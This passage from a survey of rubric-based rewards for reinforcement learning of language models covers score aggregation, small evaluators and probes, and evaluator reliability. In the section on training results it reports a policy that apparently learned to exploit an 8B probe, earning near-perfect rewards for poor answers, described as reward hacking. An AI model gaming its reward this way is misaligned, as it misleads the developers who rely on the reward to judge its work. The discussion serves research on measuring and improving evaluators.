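Here $m_k$ is the evaluator's average score on criterion $k$ for responses that really meet it, and $u_k$ is its average score for responses that don't. The criterion's influence on the reward is $w_k \Delta_k$. Suppose the evaluator's scores are log-probability margins, and the gain $\Delta_k$ is 20 for "advises offering fluids" but only 5 for "explains the dose", because the evaluator is less confident when judging explanations. With equal weights, the fluids criterion has four times as much influence as the dose criterion.

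Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make the rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues tried this with a Mistral-7B evaluator on a dataset with a correct label for every criterion. The raw margins put 75.3% of groups in exactly the right order. Rescaling lowered this to 70.3%, even though the researchers used the correct labels to do it. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the evaluator's random errors on that criterion.

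Their own method leaves the gains unequal and limits extreme scores instead. It finds a typical low score and a typical high score in the current group, then moves any score outside that range to the nearer limit. This put 77.2% of groups in the right order. Counting "yes" verdicts ordered only 31.4% correctly because it produced so many ties.

The clipped scores also helped in training. Fan and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B policy with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the evaluator and repeated each run with three random seeds. On WritingBench, where a separate model scores the answers, the policy started at 43.3 out of 100. It reached 45.8 with raw margins, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipped margins. All three used the same weights and evaluator, so the differences in results came from the form of the scores.

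In the same study, using the dataset's official importance weights instead of equal weights lowered ranking accuracy in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. However, the study defined the correct order by an unweighted count of the criteria each response met, which favoured equal weights and weakens the evidence against importance weights.

Another option is to replace the fixed weights with a statistical model of the criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses one from educational testing, and its best version scored 1.7 points higher on average than ordinary GRPO. But the method scored 0.2 points lower with one smaller policy.

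### Minimum requirements

In a weighted sum, a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. Response D scores only 2 for accuracy, but its completeness and clarity scores bring its reward to within 0.7 of A's. For medical advice, a developer may not want clear writing to compensate for wrong facts, and could set the reward to 0 whenever accuracy is below 3.

D's reward then falls from 3.5 to 0, and the other rewards stay the same. But the standard deviation rises from 0.26 to 1.76, so every advantage changes. A's advantage is now 0.65, B's and C's are 0.54, and D's is −1.73. A's lead over B shrinks from about 0.77 to 0.11. The rule protects accuracy, but the policy now learns little from this group except to avoid responses like D.

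A minimum requirement also gives evaluator errors near the threshold a larger effect on the reward. If the evaluator mistakenly scores B's accuracy as 2, the ordinary weighted sum falls from 4.0 to 3.5, but with the minimum requirement the reward falls to 0. If all four responses are below the threshold, they all get 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group, even if one of them was much closer to acceptable. This is most likely on hard prompts and early in training, when partial credit would help most.

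A gentler version withholds only the credit for the other qualities, so D would keep the 1.0 it earned for accuracy but lose the 2.5 it earned for completeness and clarity. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Brevity was easier to learn, so the policies maximised it first and became less accurate for a while. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter policy exceeded the limit.

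Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GRPO, the policy's accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths competition, rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of its responses that exceeded the limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%.

### One overall score for the whole rubric

A developer can avoid choosing weights by showing the evaluator the entire rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. They compared it with explicit aggregation, in which the evaluator marks each criterion and software computes the weighted sum.

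The researchers used about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both using reference answers. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, generated 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. Training ran for 300 steps of GRPO. Explicit aggregation used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The researchers worded pitfalls positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so a response earned points for avoiding them.

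There were three main alternatives for comparison. In the first, the evaluator scored the response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the second, it compared the response with the reference answer and then scored it, also from 1 to 10. The third was a weighted sum of four general criteria, such as being concise and containing no factual errors, that were the same for every prompt.

Implicit aggregation did best overall. Its relative gains over scoring without a rubric were up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It did only slightly better than scoring with a reference answer. The four general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from the policy learning what this evaluator rewards.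 The GPQA-Diamond gain is more convincing because that test has an answer key.

A second experiment helps to separate the value of the rubric from the value of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, with these scores:

| Reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One score, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
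| One score after reading the rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The evaluator saw the reference answer in the top row, while only the model writing the rubric saw it in the bottom row. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well as a reference answer without a rubric, and using both did better. Human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, slightly below the model-written rubrics with reference answers.

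The importance labels didn't seem to help. Training with all the criteria and their labels gave a score of 37.2%, compared with 38.8% without the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the less important ones were useful. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because language models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

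Inconsistent wording may be another reason. One published pitfall describes a fault, "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrecting a patient's acidity, while another describes a requirement, that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility. Both have a weight of −1, so an evaluator that took the wording literally would penalise a response for getting the solubility point right.

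Implicit aggregation needs only one evaluator call for each response, and it can let one terrible mistake outweigh several small virtues. But the developer can't see which criterion lowered a response's score, or check the arithmetic. Whole-number scores from 1 to 10 also leave many of the 16 responses tied. Gunjal and colleagues found explicit weighted sums more controllable but sometimes brittle, and left the choice to the developer.

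The study's finding that rubrics help smaller judges most is also about implicit aggregation. In the test behind that finding, o3 created the worse answers by deliberately damaging good ones. The researchers also trained policies with evaluators of different sizes. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the evaluator, the policy scored 26.7% when the evaluator was given the rubric and 22.0% when it wasn't. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%.

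The rubric brought the small evaluator close to the commercial one, but with a 14-billion-parameter evaluator it raised the score only from 24.9% to 25.0%. The 7B evaluator with a rubric also produced a better policy than the 14B or 32B evaluator did, which suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise.

### Normalising each dimension separately

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) changes the order of the calculation. GRPO adds up the scores and then normalises the total. GDPO normalises each dimension within the group and then adds up the results:

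$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{s_{i,k} - \operatorname{mean}(s_{1,k}, \dots, s_{G,k})}{\operatorname{std}(s_{1,k}, \dots, s_{G,k})}.$$

$s_{i,k}$ is response $i$'s score on dimension $k$. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that adding more dimensions doesn't make the updates larger. Before that step, the four responses from the worked example come out like this:

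| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.34 | −1.51 | −1.00 | 0.02 |
| B | −0.45 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.45 | −0.30 | −1.00 | −0.07 |
| D | −1.34 | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

B and C no longer tie, but B has also overtaken A. The clarity scores are all 4 or 5, so their standard deviation is smaller than that of the accuracy scores, which run from 2 to 5. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes a point of clarity count for more relative to a point of accuracy. A point of accuracy was worth 2.5 points of clarity under the original weights, but only about 1.1 after normalising. GDPO stops a dimension with widely spread scores from dominating the reward, but the weights alone no longer determine how much a point on each dimension counts.

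Normalising can also amplify noise. Suppose eight responses all deserve a 4 for clarity, but the evaluator mistakenly gives one a 5. That response gets a normalised clarity score of 2.65, as if it were exceptionally clear. *RAGEN-2* (2026) similarly proves that in ordinary GRPO, the normalised update gets noisier as the spread of rewards on a prompt shrinks. GDPO divides by a spread for every dimension, so the problem can arise on each one.

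Liu and colleagues got better results with GDPO than with GRPO in most of their tests. In one, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried a simpler way to preserve differences between totals, which was to remove the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, but the resulting model produced no correctly formatted answers.

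On the maths task, GDPO also made better use of the rule that rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. The 7B policy reached 57.7% on AIME, and 12.3% of its responses exceeded the length limit. Results for code were more mixed. With three rewards, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs.

All of these rewards came from programs, which don't make the random errors that a language-model evaluator does. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) ran a more relevant test in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, with Qwen3-4B as the policy and GPT-4.1 mini as the evaluator. They sorted rubric criteria into a few dimensions for each subject, normalised each dimension as GDPO does, and averaged them with equal weights.

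On Arena-Hard v2.0, a chat benchmark, their method averaged 72.5 late in training, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary weighted sum. It also improved results in science and medicine, though by only 1.9 points in medicine. Averaging the dimensions equally without normalising them scored 64.8, worse than the weighted sum, so the improvement in chat came from normalising the dimensions and not just from weighting them equally.

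Equal weights can produce a bad ranking, though. In the worked example, they would put D second, ahead of A and C, despite its accuracy score of 2. Xia and colleagues also had to define the dimensions by hand, and another team might have grouped the criteria differently.

### Checking some criteria with a program

A rubric often mixes requirements that a program can check with others that need judgement. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLR³, which handles the two kinds separately. The method is for questions about images, where there may be an answer key for the final answer but not for the reasoning.

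For a criterion that a program can check, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time or a position in the image, and the program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. For other criteria, the same model compares the response with a written reference and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The model is never given the image, because it might then work out the answer itself and give credit for something missing from the response. A program could check about 61% of the criteria in the evaluator's training data.

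RLR³ then stretches scores that are bunched together. Suppose three responses copy a text with similarity scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99, and the threshold for stretching is 0.5. The scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the differences count for more. Next, RLR³ sets the reward to 0 if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. It does the same for repetitive text, mixed languages and excessive length.

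Together, these steps can give a nearly perfect response a reward of 0. If the other scores are as above, stretching lowers a response's scores on two essential criteria from 0.95 to 0.75. RLR³ then treats both criteria as only partly met and sets the whole reward to 0.

Before using the evaluator, the researchers had several large models score sample responses, then trained the evaluator by reinforcement learning to match their median score on each criterion. Its accuracy on individual criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%. Training it to imitate the same median scores without reinforcement learning reached 94.3%, so most of the gain came from the scores themselves.

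They then trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model, on three collections of questions. Before training, it averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. Training on answer checks alone raised the average to 76.4–77.4, depending on the collection, and RLR³ raised it to 77.7–78.2. For both methods, the researchers reported the saved version of the model that scored best on those benchmarks, so these scores are probably a little high. The comparison changes the rubric, the evaluator and the aggregation together, so it doesn't show how much the minimum requirement contributed.

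The evidence for the program checks is more direct. Yu and colleagues gave the evaluator 1,000 deliberately bad responses and counted how often it gave them undeserved credit. On responses designed to fool it, this happened 18.0% of the time with program checks and 21.2% without them. On responses that never gave a final answer, the rates were 11.5% and 15.1%. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% either way, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the benefit.

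### Other uses for the scores

Outside GRPO, a developer can use the same scores to choose which of several generated responses to show the user. This needs no training, and only the top of the ranking has to be right. In tests by Fan and colleagues, the highest clipped score from Mistral-7B went to a truly best response 90.2% of the time, although the scores ranked the whole group correctly only 77.2% of the time.

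Scores can also be used to create preference pairs for training another model, as LexReward does. In the worked example, a developer might pair A as the preferred response with D as the rejected one. B and C wouldn't make a pair. A pair records which response was preferred, but not by how much.

Finally, scores can be used to choose which prompts to train on. Before training with RLR³, the researchers had the untrained policy answer every question eight times. They kept a question only if at least one answer failed an essential criterion, which reduced one collection from 38,870 questions to 9,551. This filter removes questions that the policy already answers reliably. But it keeps any question with a faulty essential criterion that good answers fail, so bad rubrics may make up a larger share of the filtered data than of the original.

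## How well do small evaluators work, on fixed tests and in training?

Every rule for combining scores depends on the evaluator marking the criteria correctly. Developers can check this with a fixed test, which compares the evaluator's marks with reference marks on stored responses. They can also train a policy with the evaluator and measure how good the policy becomes. Xie and colleagues did both with the same family of small models, and the two tests ranked the evaluators differently.

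### Results on the fixed tests

The study uses two datasets, and GPT-4o supplied the reference marks for both. PointRubric, the general-purpose set described earlier, has six criteria and four responses of varied quality for each prompt. Its accuracy score counts hard constraints three times as much as softer qualities. RaR-Science-Static uses the same kind of rubric as the later training runs. It contains 1,500 science questions from Gunjal and colleagues' collection. Each question has 6 to 11 criteria of its own and two responses, one the collection's reference answer and the other written by Qwen3-4B. The score on this set is macro-F1.

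The researchers tested Qwen3 models of four sizes with three readouts: written verdicts, log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and a probe. Then they fine-tuned each model to write GPT-4o's verdicts and tested all three readouts again. Each cell shows the score before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | PointRubric, written | PointRubric, log-prob. | PointRubric, probe | Science, written | Science, log-prob. | Science, probe |
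|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.370 → 0.560 | 0.582 → 0.604 | 0.802 → 0.820 | 0.413 → 0.607 | 0.433 → 0.605 | 0.793 → 0.796 |
| 1.7B | 0.518 → 0.902 | 0.766 → 0.713 | 0.875 → 0.845 | 0.443 → 0.708 | 0.449 → 0.520 | 0.835 → 0.828 |
| 4B | 0.790 → 0.808 | 0.893 → 0.892 | 0.913 → 0.906 | 0.496 → 0.673 | 0.738 → 0.794 | 0.851 → 0.845 |
| 8B | 0.888 → 0.846 | 0.907 → 0.895 | 0.914 → 0.912 | 0.609 → 0.642 | 0.756 → 0.754 | 0.864 → 0.861 |

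Before fine-tuning, the probe's lead was larger on the science questions. Even the 0.6B model's probe (0.793) beat the 8B model's written verdicts (0.609) and log-probabilities (0.756). The gap was widest at 1.7B, where written verdicts scored 0.443, log-probabilities 0.449 and the probe 0.835. The small model's activations evidently hold information about whether a response meets a criterion, and much of it is lost when the model writes its verdict.

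Most of the errors in the 1.7B model's written verdicts were undeserved credit. Of 4,518 verdicts on the science test, 33.7% were wrongly "met" and only 4.2% wrongly "not met". For example, one question asks for the main process that releases energy in stars, and the response is "Conversion of hydrogen into helium via nuclear fusion." One criterion requires the response to explain that fusion turns mass into energy. The model wrote that the response met this criterion, although it doesn't explain this. The probe correctly judged the criterion "not met". The probe's errors were more evenly split, with 6.7% wrongly "met" and 9.0% wrongly "not met".

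Part of the probe's lead comes from training on GPT-4o's marks, because the test measures agreement with GPT-4o and the original models had no such examples. The researchers also tuned the probe's cut-off between "met" and "not met" on the development set, but left the cut-off for log-probabilities at zero. If the log-probabilities lean towards "Yes" as the written verdicts do, a higher cut-off might have closed some of the gap, but the paper doesn't report trying one.

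Fine-tuning trains the written verdicts on the same marks as the probe, which makes the comparison fairer. On PointRubric, it put the 1.7B model's written verdicts (0.902) ahead of its original probe (0.875). On the science questions, it improved written verdicts at every size and log-probabilities for the three smaller models, but the 1.7B model's written verdicts reached only 0.708, still far below its probe. The 1.7B model's log-probabilities and the 8B model's written verdicts got worse on PointRubric, and the only probes that improved were the two on the 0.6B model. A team that can read a model's activations therefore seems to have little reason to fine-tune the model before probing it.

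### Results in training

For the training runs, Xie and colleagues started each time from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no training in following instructions. They trained it with GRPO on 1,600 science prompts, sampling four responses to each, and changed only the evaluator between runs. After 800 steps, GPT-4o graded each policy's answers to 100 reserved questions:

| Evaluator used as the reward | Macro-F1 on the fixed science test | Policy's final score | 95% interval |
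|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The fixed-test scores are only a rough guide to how well the evaluators worked in these runs, because the researchers fitted the 1.7B reward probe separately, on 500 labelled responses instead of 2,400.

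Training with each of the five evaluators more than doubled the policy's score. Some of that gain was probably easy to get. For example, when asked to work out the partial pressures of some gases, the untrained policy repeated definitions and scored 0, and almost any sensible reward would discourage that. The differences between the evaluators are more informative, because the ones that were more accurate on the fixed test didn't always train better policies. The 8B probe was the most accurate but trained the worst policy, while the 8B model's written verdicts were the least accurate but trained the second-best.

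To find out why, the researchers looked at eight groups of four responses saved at step 800. The 8B probe gave the responses an average reward of 1.000 and scored every one above 0.95. The average standard deviation within a group was 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe and 0.102 for the written verdicts. They suggest that the larger probes left GRPO with too little variation to learn from.

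This explanation is plausible but incomplete. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the policy would keep changing, but in response to reward differences in the fourth decimal place, which are probably mostly noise.

The rewards also can't have been this uniform from the start, or the policy would hardly have improved from 0.232 to 0.506. The policy more likely learned during training to write answers that the 8B probe scored close to 1, whether or not they were good. GPT-4o gave that policy's answers about half marks on average. One answer that scored 0 kept repeating the label that normally introduces an assistant's reply. This pattern looks like reward hacking, which a fixed test can't detect because its responses existed before training began.

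The 1.7B probe also gave generous rewards, averaging 0.911 at step 800 for a policy that GPT-4o scored at 0.643. Rewards from the written verdicts averaged 0.706 for a policy that GPT-4o scored at 0.594. These gaps are approximate because the rewards and the GPT-4o scores probably come from different questions. Still, longer training might have produced the same outcome with the 1.7B probe as with the 8B one. The paper gives no reward statistics for the 4B probe, so it isn't clear whether saturation also explains the 4B result.

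The small probe's clearest advantage is its speed. By step 800 a policy had written 25,600 responses, which required roughly 190,000 verdicts. The 8B model needed 24.98 hours of judging time and the 1.7B probe needed 2.33, a ratio of 10.7. But training with the probe was only 1.26 times faster, taking 8 hours 52 minutes instead of 11 hours 12 minutes. The speedup is smaller because judging calls run in parallel, so 25 hours of judging fits into an 11-hour run, and because the policy still has to generate responses and update its weights. The shorter judging time matters most to a team with too little hardware to run many judging calls at once.

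### Does the small probe really train a better policy?

The claim that the 1.7B probe beats the 8B written verdicts depends on a difference of 0.049. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.07, which accounts only for the choice of the 100 questions. The paper reports one training run for each evaluator, so how much the scores would vary between runs is unknown.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4o supplied both the probe's training labels and the final scores. If GPT-4o gives too much credit to a certain kind of answer, the probe will learn to reward it, the policy will learn to write it, and GPT-4o will then give the policy a high score. The 8B written verdicts came from a model that hadn't trained on GPT-4o's labels, so the policy trained on them had no such advantage. This advantage could easily account for a difference of 0.049, though it doesn't guarantee a good result, since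 the 8B probe's policy came last.

Xie and colleagues used other graders to compare the policy trained with the 1.7B probe with the untrained policy, but not with the policy trained with the 8B model. Members of the research team read 100 pairs of answers without knowing which policy had written which. They preferred the probe-trained policy in 72 pairs and the untrained policy in 6, with 13 ties and 9 they were unsure about. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, accuracy rose from 33.5% before training to 38.8% after. These results are good evidence that training with the small probe improved the policy, but they don't show that it worked better than training with the 8B model.

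The paper's appendix also reports that GPT-5 agreed with GPT-4o on 85.3% of individual verdicts, but these verdicts were on a fixed set of responses that neither trained policy had written. Having GPT-5 or human readers grade the 100 answers from each policy would be cheap and would test the claim directly.

In the small *Autorubric* training run described earlier, the score from the training evaluator, a Gemini model, rose by about 0.05. When GPT-5.4-mini graded fresh responses from the policy before and after training, the gain was only 0.023, which could be due to chance (p = 0.243). A later section covers Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of cheap and strong evaluators.

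### Benchmarks of criterion-by-criterion judging

All of these fixed-test scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, so it matters how often GPT-4o is right. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,486 verdicts about whether a response follows one requirement of an instruction. It used only criteria on which four strong judges had disagreed when marking the whole rubric at once. The four then judged each criterion separately. If they now agreed, the criterion went into the easy set. If they still disagreed but two reasoning models reached the same verdict, it went into the hard set.

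On the easy set, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria) of 84.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Among the small models, Qwen3-8B reached 81.7%, Qwen2.5-7B 65.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 63.8%. On the hard set, GPT-4o scored 56.0%, and the researchers didn't test the small models. Some of these apparent errors will be mistakes in the benchmark, since human annotators agreed with only 85.0% of a sample of its labels. Ordinary criteria should also be easier to judge than disputed ones. Even so, a probe trained on GPT-4o's labels will have learned from some incorrect labels, which are likely to be concentrated in the difficult cases.

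Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, used human labels for all 2,458 of their verdicts. Some concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and others concern logs of coding agents at work, which average 49,400. These are their balanced accuracies:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
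| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Best model tested | 94.7 | 89.4 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

Qwen3.5-9B, a recent 9-billion-parameter model, is fairly close to the best model at judging reports but far behind at judging coding logs, where the evidence for one criterion may be spread over many steps. How recent a model is matters as much as its size here. Llama-3.1-8B, about the same size but two years older, is close to guessing on reports, while tripling the size of the Qwen model adds less than two points.

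Human annotators disagree on some verdicts too. In the study by Peng and colleagues, two groups of annotators agreed on 90.4% of the verdicts before settling their disagreements, a Cohen's kappa of 0.808. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and a value of 1 is perfect. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.841 for 3,695 verdicts on research reports.

Accuracy on both benchmarks also depends on the judging procedure. In tests by Pan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% when it judged criteria separately and 69.9% when it judged the whole rubric at once. Writing out its reasoning before each separate verdict added 8.4 points. On coding logs, every model Peng and colleagues tested was less accurate when it judged four or five criteria in one call, often by more than ten points, though the effect was small on reports. The 8-billion-parameter evaluator that Yu and colleagues distilled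 from a 32-billion-parameter one marks the whole rubric in a single pass to save time. Training it in that format may reduce the loss of accuracy, but nobody seems to have measured that loss.

Weaker judges are also more sensitive to prompt wording. A prompt that required the criterion to be met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding logs by 11.8 points, while one that accepted equivalent wording lowered it by 5.2. A small model that seems inadequate with one prompt may therefore be adequate with another.

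### When judges make the same mistakes

Like a probe, a "decision model" gives probabilities without writing any text, in its case for a fixed set of answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models with three inexpensive text-writing judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, using 5,003 verdicts from nine sets of human judgements. The decision models were Jev, a commercial model, and Perplexity's Decider, a 27-billion-parameter fine-tuned Qwen model with open weights.

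The Decider was significantly more accurate than a text-writing judge in 8 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 5. The text-writing judges cost at least 18 times as much. The Decider has 27 billion parameters, so it isn't small by this literature's standards, but the result supports the idea that an evaluator can judge well without writing anything. This result is stronger evidence than agreement with GPT-4o because the labels came from people.

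However, the two kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes. When the Decider was confidently wrong, the text-writing judges gave the same wrong answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 47.9% expected if their errors were independent. On graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters. GPT-5's agreement with GPT-4o may therefore come partly from shared mistakes. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that clarifying a rubric made language-model judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

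Peng and colleagues found a 16.1% overlap in errors between three leading models on research reports, which they describe as surprisingly low. This is lower than in the other study but still higher than chance would predict, since two independent judges that were each wrong 8% of the time would have only about 4% of their combined errors in common. The criteria may explain the difference between the studies, because this benchmark left out ambiguous requirements and used only yes/no labels.

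### New domains, new questions and better responses

An evaluator is cheaper if a developer can reuse it on a new subject. Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7B probe on science rubrics. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.718 on medical rubrics, against 0.782 for a probe trained on medical rubrics. The medical probe scored 0.702 on science rubrics, against 0.754 for the science probe. These losses are modest, but both sets of rubrics come from Gunjal and colleagues and have the same format. Rubrics for legal drafting or long conversations could differ much more.

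Surprisingly, the science probe's total scores for medical responses correlated more strongly with GPT-4o's (0.789) than the medical probe's did (0.620). Errors on separate criteria can cancel out in the total, which is what the policy trains on. A developer choosing an evaluator for a new domain should therefore compare total scores as well as verdicts on individual criteria.

Adding responses from two models outside the Qwen family caused a bigger drop, from 0.835 to 0.741, in the enlarged science test described earlier. Half of that test was still the original responses, so the drop on the new ones must have been larger. The probe agreed with GPT-4o on about 84% of verdicts for the original responses and 75% for the whole enlarged set, which implies only about 65% for the new responses. The policy and the evaluators in the training runs were Qwen models, so those runs didn't test whether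 the probe can train a policy from another family.

A judge can also become less accurate as the policy improves. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, fine-tuned judges with 8 and 24 billion parameters to pick the correct one of two answers. In their maths experiment, the training answers came from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems, and the test answers came from newer models that solved 42–50%. Every judge was less accurate on the newer models' answers, with all three training methods. Judges trained on the newer models' answers did better on them and remained fairly accurate on the older models' answers. The judges were also less accurate on questions that were not in their training data.

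These judges compared pairs of answers to questions with a known solution, so the results may not carry over exactly to rubrics. But a policy's answers also go from weak to stronger during reinforcement learning, while its evaluator usually stays fixed. One response is to train the evaluator on a wider range of material from the start. *AdvancedIF* (2025) first fine-tuned its evaluator to imitate experts' verdicts, then used reinforcement learning on a broader set of prompts, rewarding the evaluator for matching the experts.

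Another option is to keep updating the evaluator. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained first on older models' answers and then on newer models' answers adapted to both more evenly than judges trained on either alone. For a probe, this would mean labelling some of the policy's latest responses every few hundred steps and refitting the probe. At the price Xie and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's labels, each round of 500 responses would cost about $2.43.

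## Why does the same response get different scores?

An evaluator can give the same response different scores. Some of the variation is random, because many evaluators sample their output, as the policy does. The rest comes from details unrelated to the response, such as the wording of the rubric, the order of the options, the direction of the scale or the version of the evaluator. In training, these differences carry over into the reward.

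### How to measure repeatability

The simplest measure is repeat agreement, which is how often the evaluator's verdicts match when a developer runs it several times on the same responses with the same prompt. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) measured this for GPT-5 mini, the evaluator in its system for writing rubrics. Over eight runs on ProfBench, a set of professional tasks with expert-written criteria, GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria.

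Raw agreement can mislead when one mark is much more common than the other. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a test in which 95% of the labels are the same. Two raters who labelled at random in those proportions would match 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

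Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5 mini's average kappa between pairs of runs was 0.943, which is consistent with 97.2% agreement if chance agreement is about 51%. For graded scores, a quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing a 5 with a 1 counts sixteen times as much as confusing a 5 with a 4. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that handles more than two runs, and 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement.

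Continuous scores, such as a weighted total, need the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the responses' true scores and $\sigma_e$ is that of the evaluator's noise. The software in *Autorubric* computes both versions of kappa but not the intraclass correlation, so a team training on continuous rewards has to add it.

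The intraclass correlation depends on the responses as well as the evaluator. If the evaluator's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is 0.80 when the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, but 0.31 when they have a standard deviation of 0.2. A test set that mixes excellent and terrible responses therefore makes an evaluator look more reliable than it will be on a trained policy's responses, which tend to resemble one another.

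### Stable evaluators can be wrong

GPT-5 mini's kappa was 0.943 between its own runs but only 0.581 with the ProfBench experts, so most of its disagreements with the experts recur on every run. Some of these disagreements may be the experts' mistakes or matters of opinion. When Tkachenko and colleagues had non-experts mark 367 of the criteria again, the non-experts' kappa with the experts was 0.281, lower than GPT-5 mini's 0.455 on the same criteria.

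*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a wider gap between consistency and agreement with people in small evaluators. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times, and nine people scored the same responses. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen for 92.3%. But their average scores correlated only weakly with the human averages, at 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. The people agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlations.

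Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average, and Qwen's were 9.5 points too high. A developer who relied on repeat agreement would have chosen Llama, the worse evaluator. The responses came from a tiny GPT-2 model, and half of them were under about 80 characters, so the exact figures may not hold for a capable policy.

### Random sampling

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three larger open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. In one task, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article. In another, they chose the better of two chatbot conversations. The accuracy columns give balanced accuracy on the summary task:

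| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

None of the judges reached 0.8 on either task. Even Qwen3-32B, the most repeatable judge, chose the same conversation on all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Taking the majority verdict helped every judge. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off sampling makes judges less accurate, but the evidence is weak because the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the usual variation between runs.

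A judge can give the same response different scores even with sampling switched off. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) set seven judges to always choose the most likely next token and ran them twice. Between 64.3% and 97.7% of the scores were the same in both runs, depending on the judge and the benchmark. A likely reason is that servers group requests differently from run to run, which changes small rounding errors and occasionally the chosen token.

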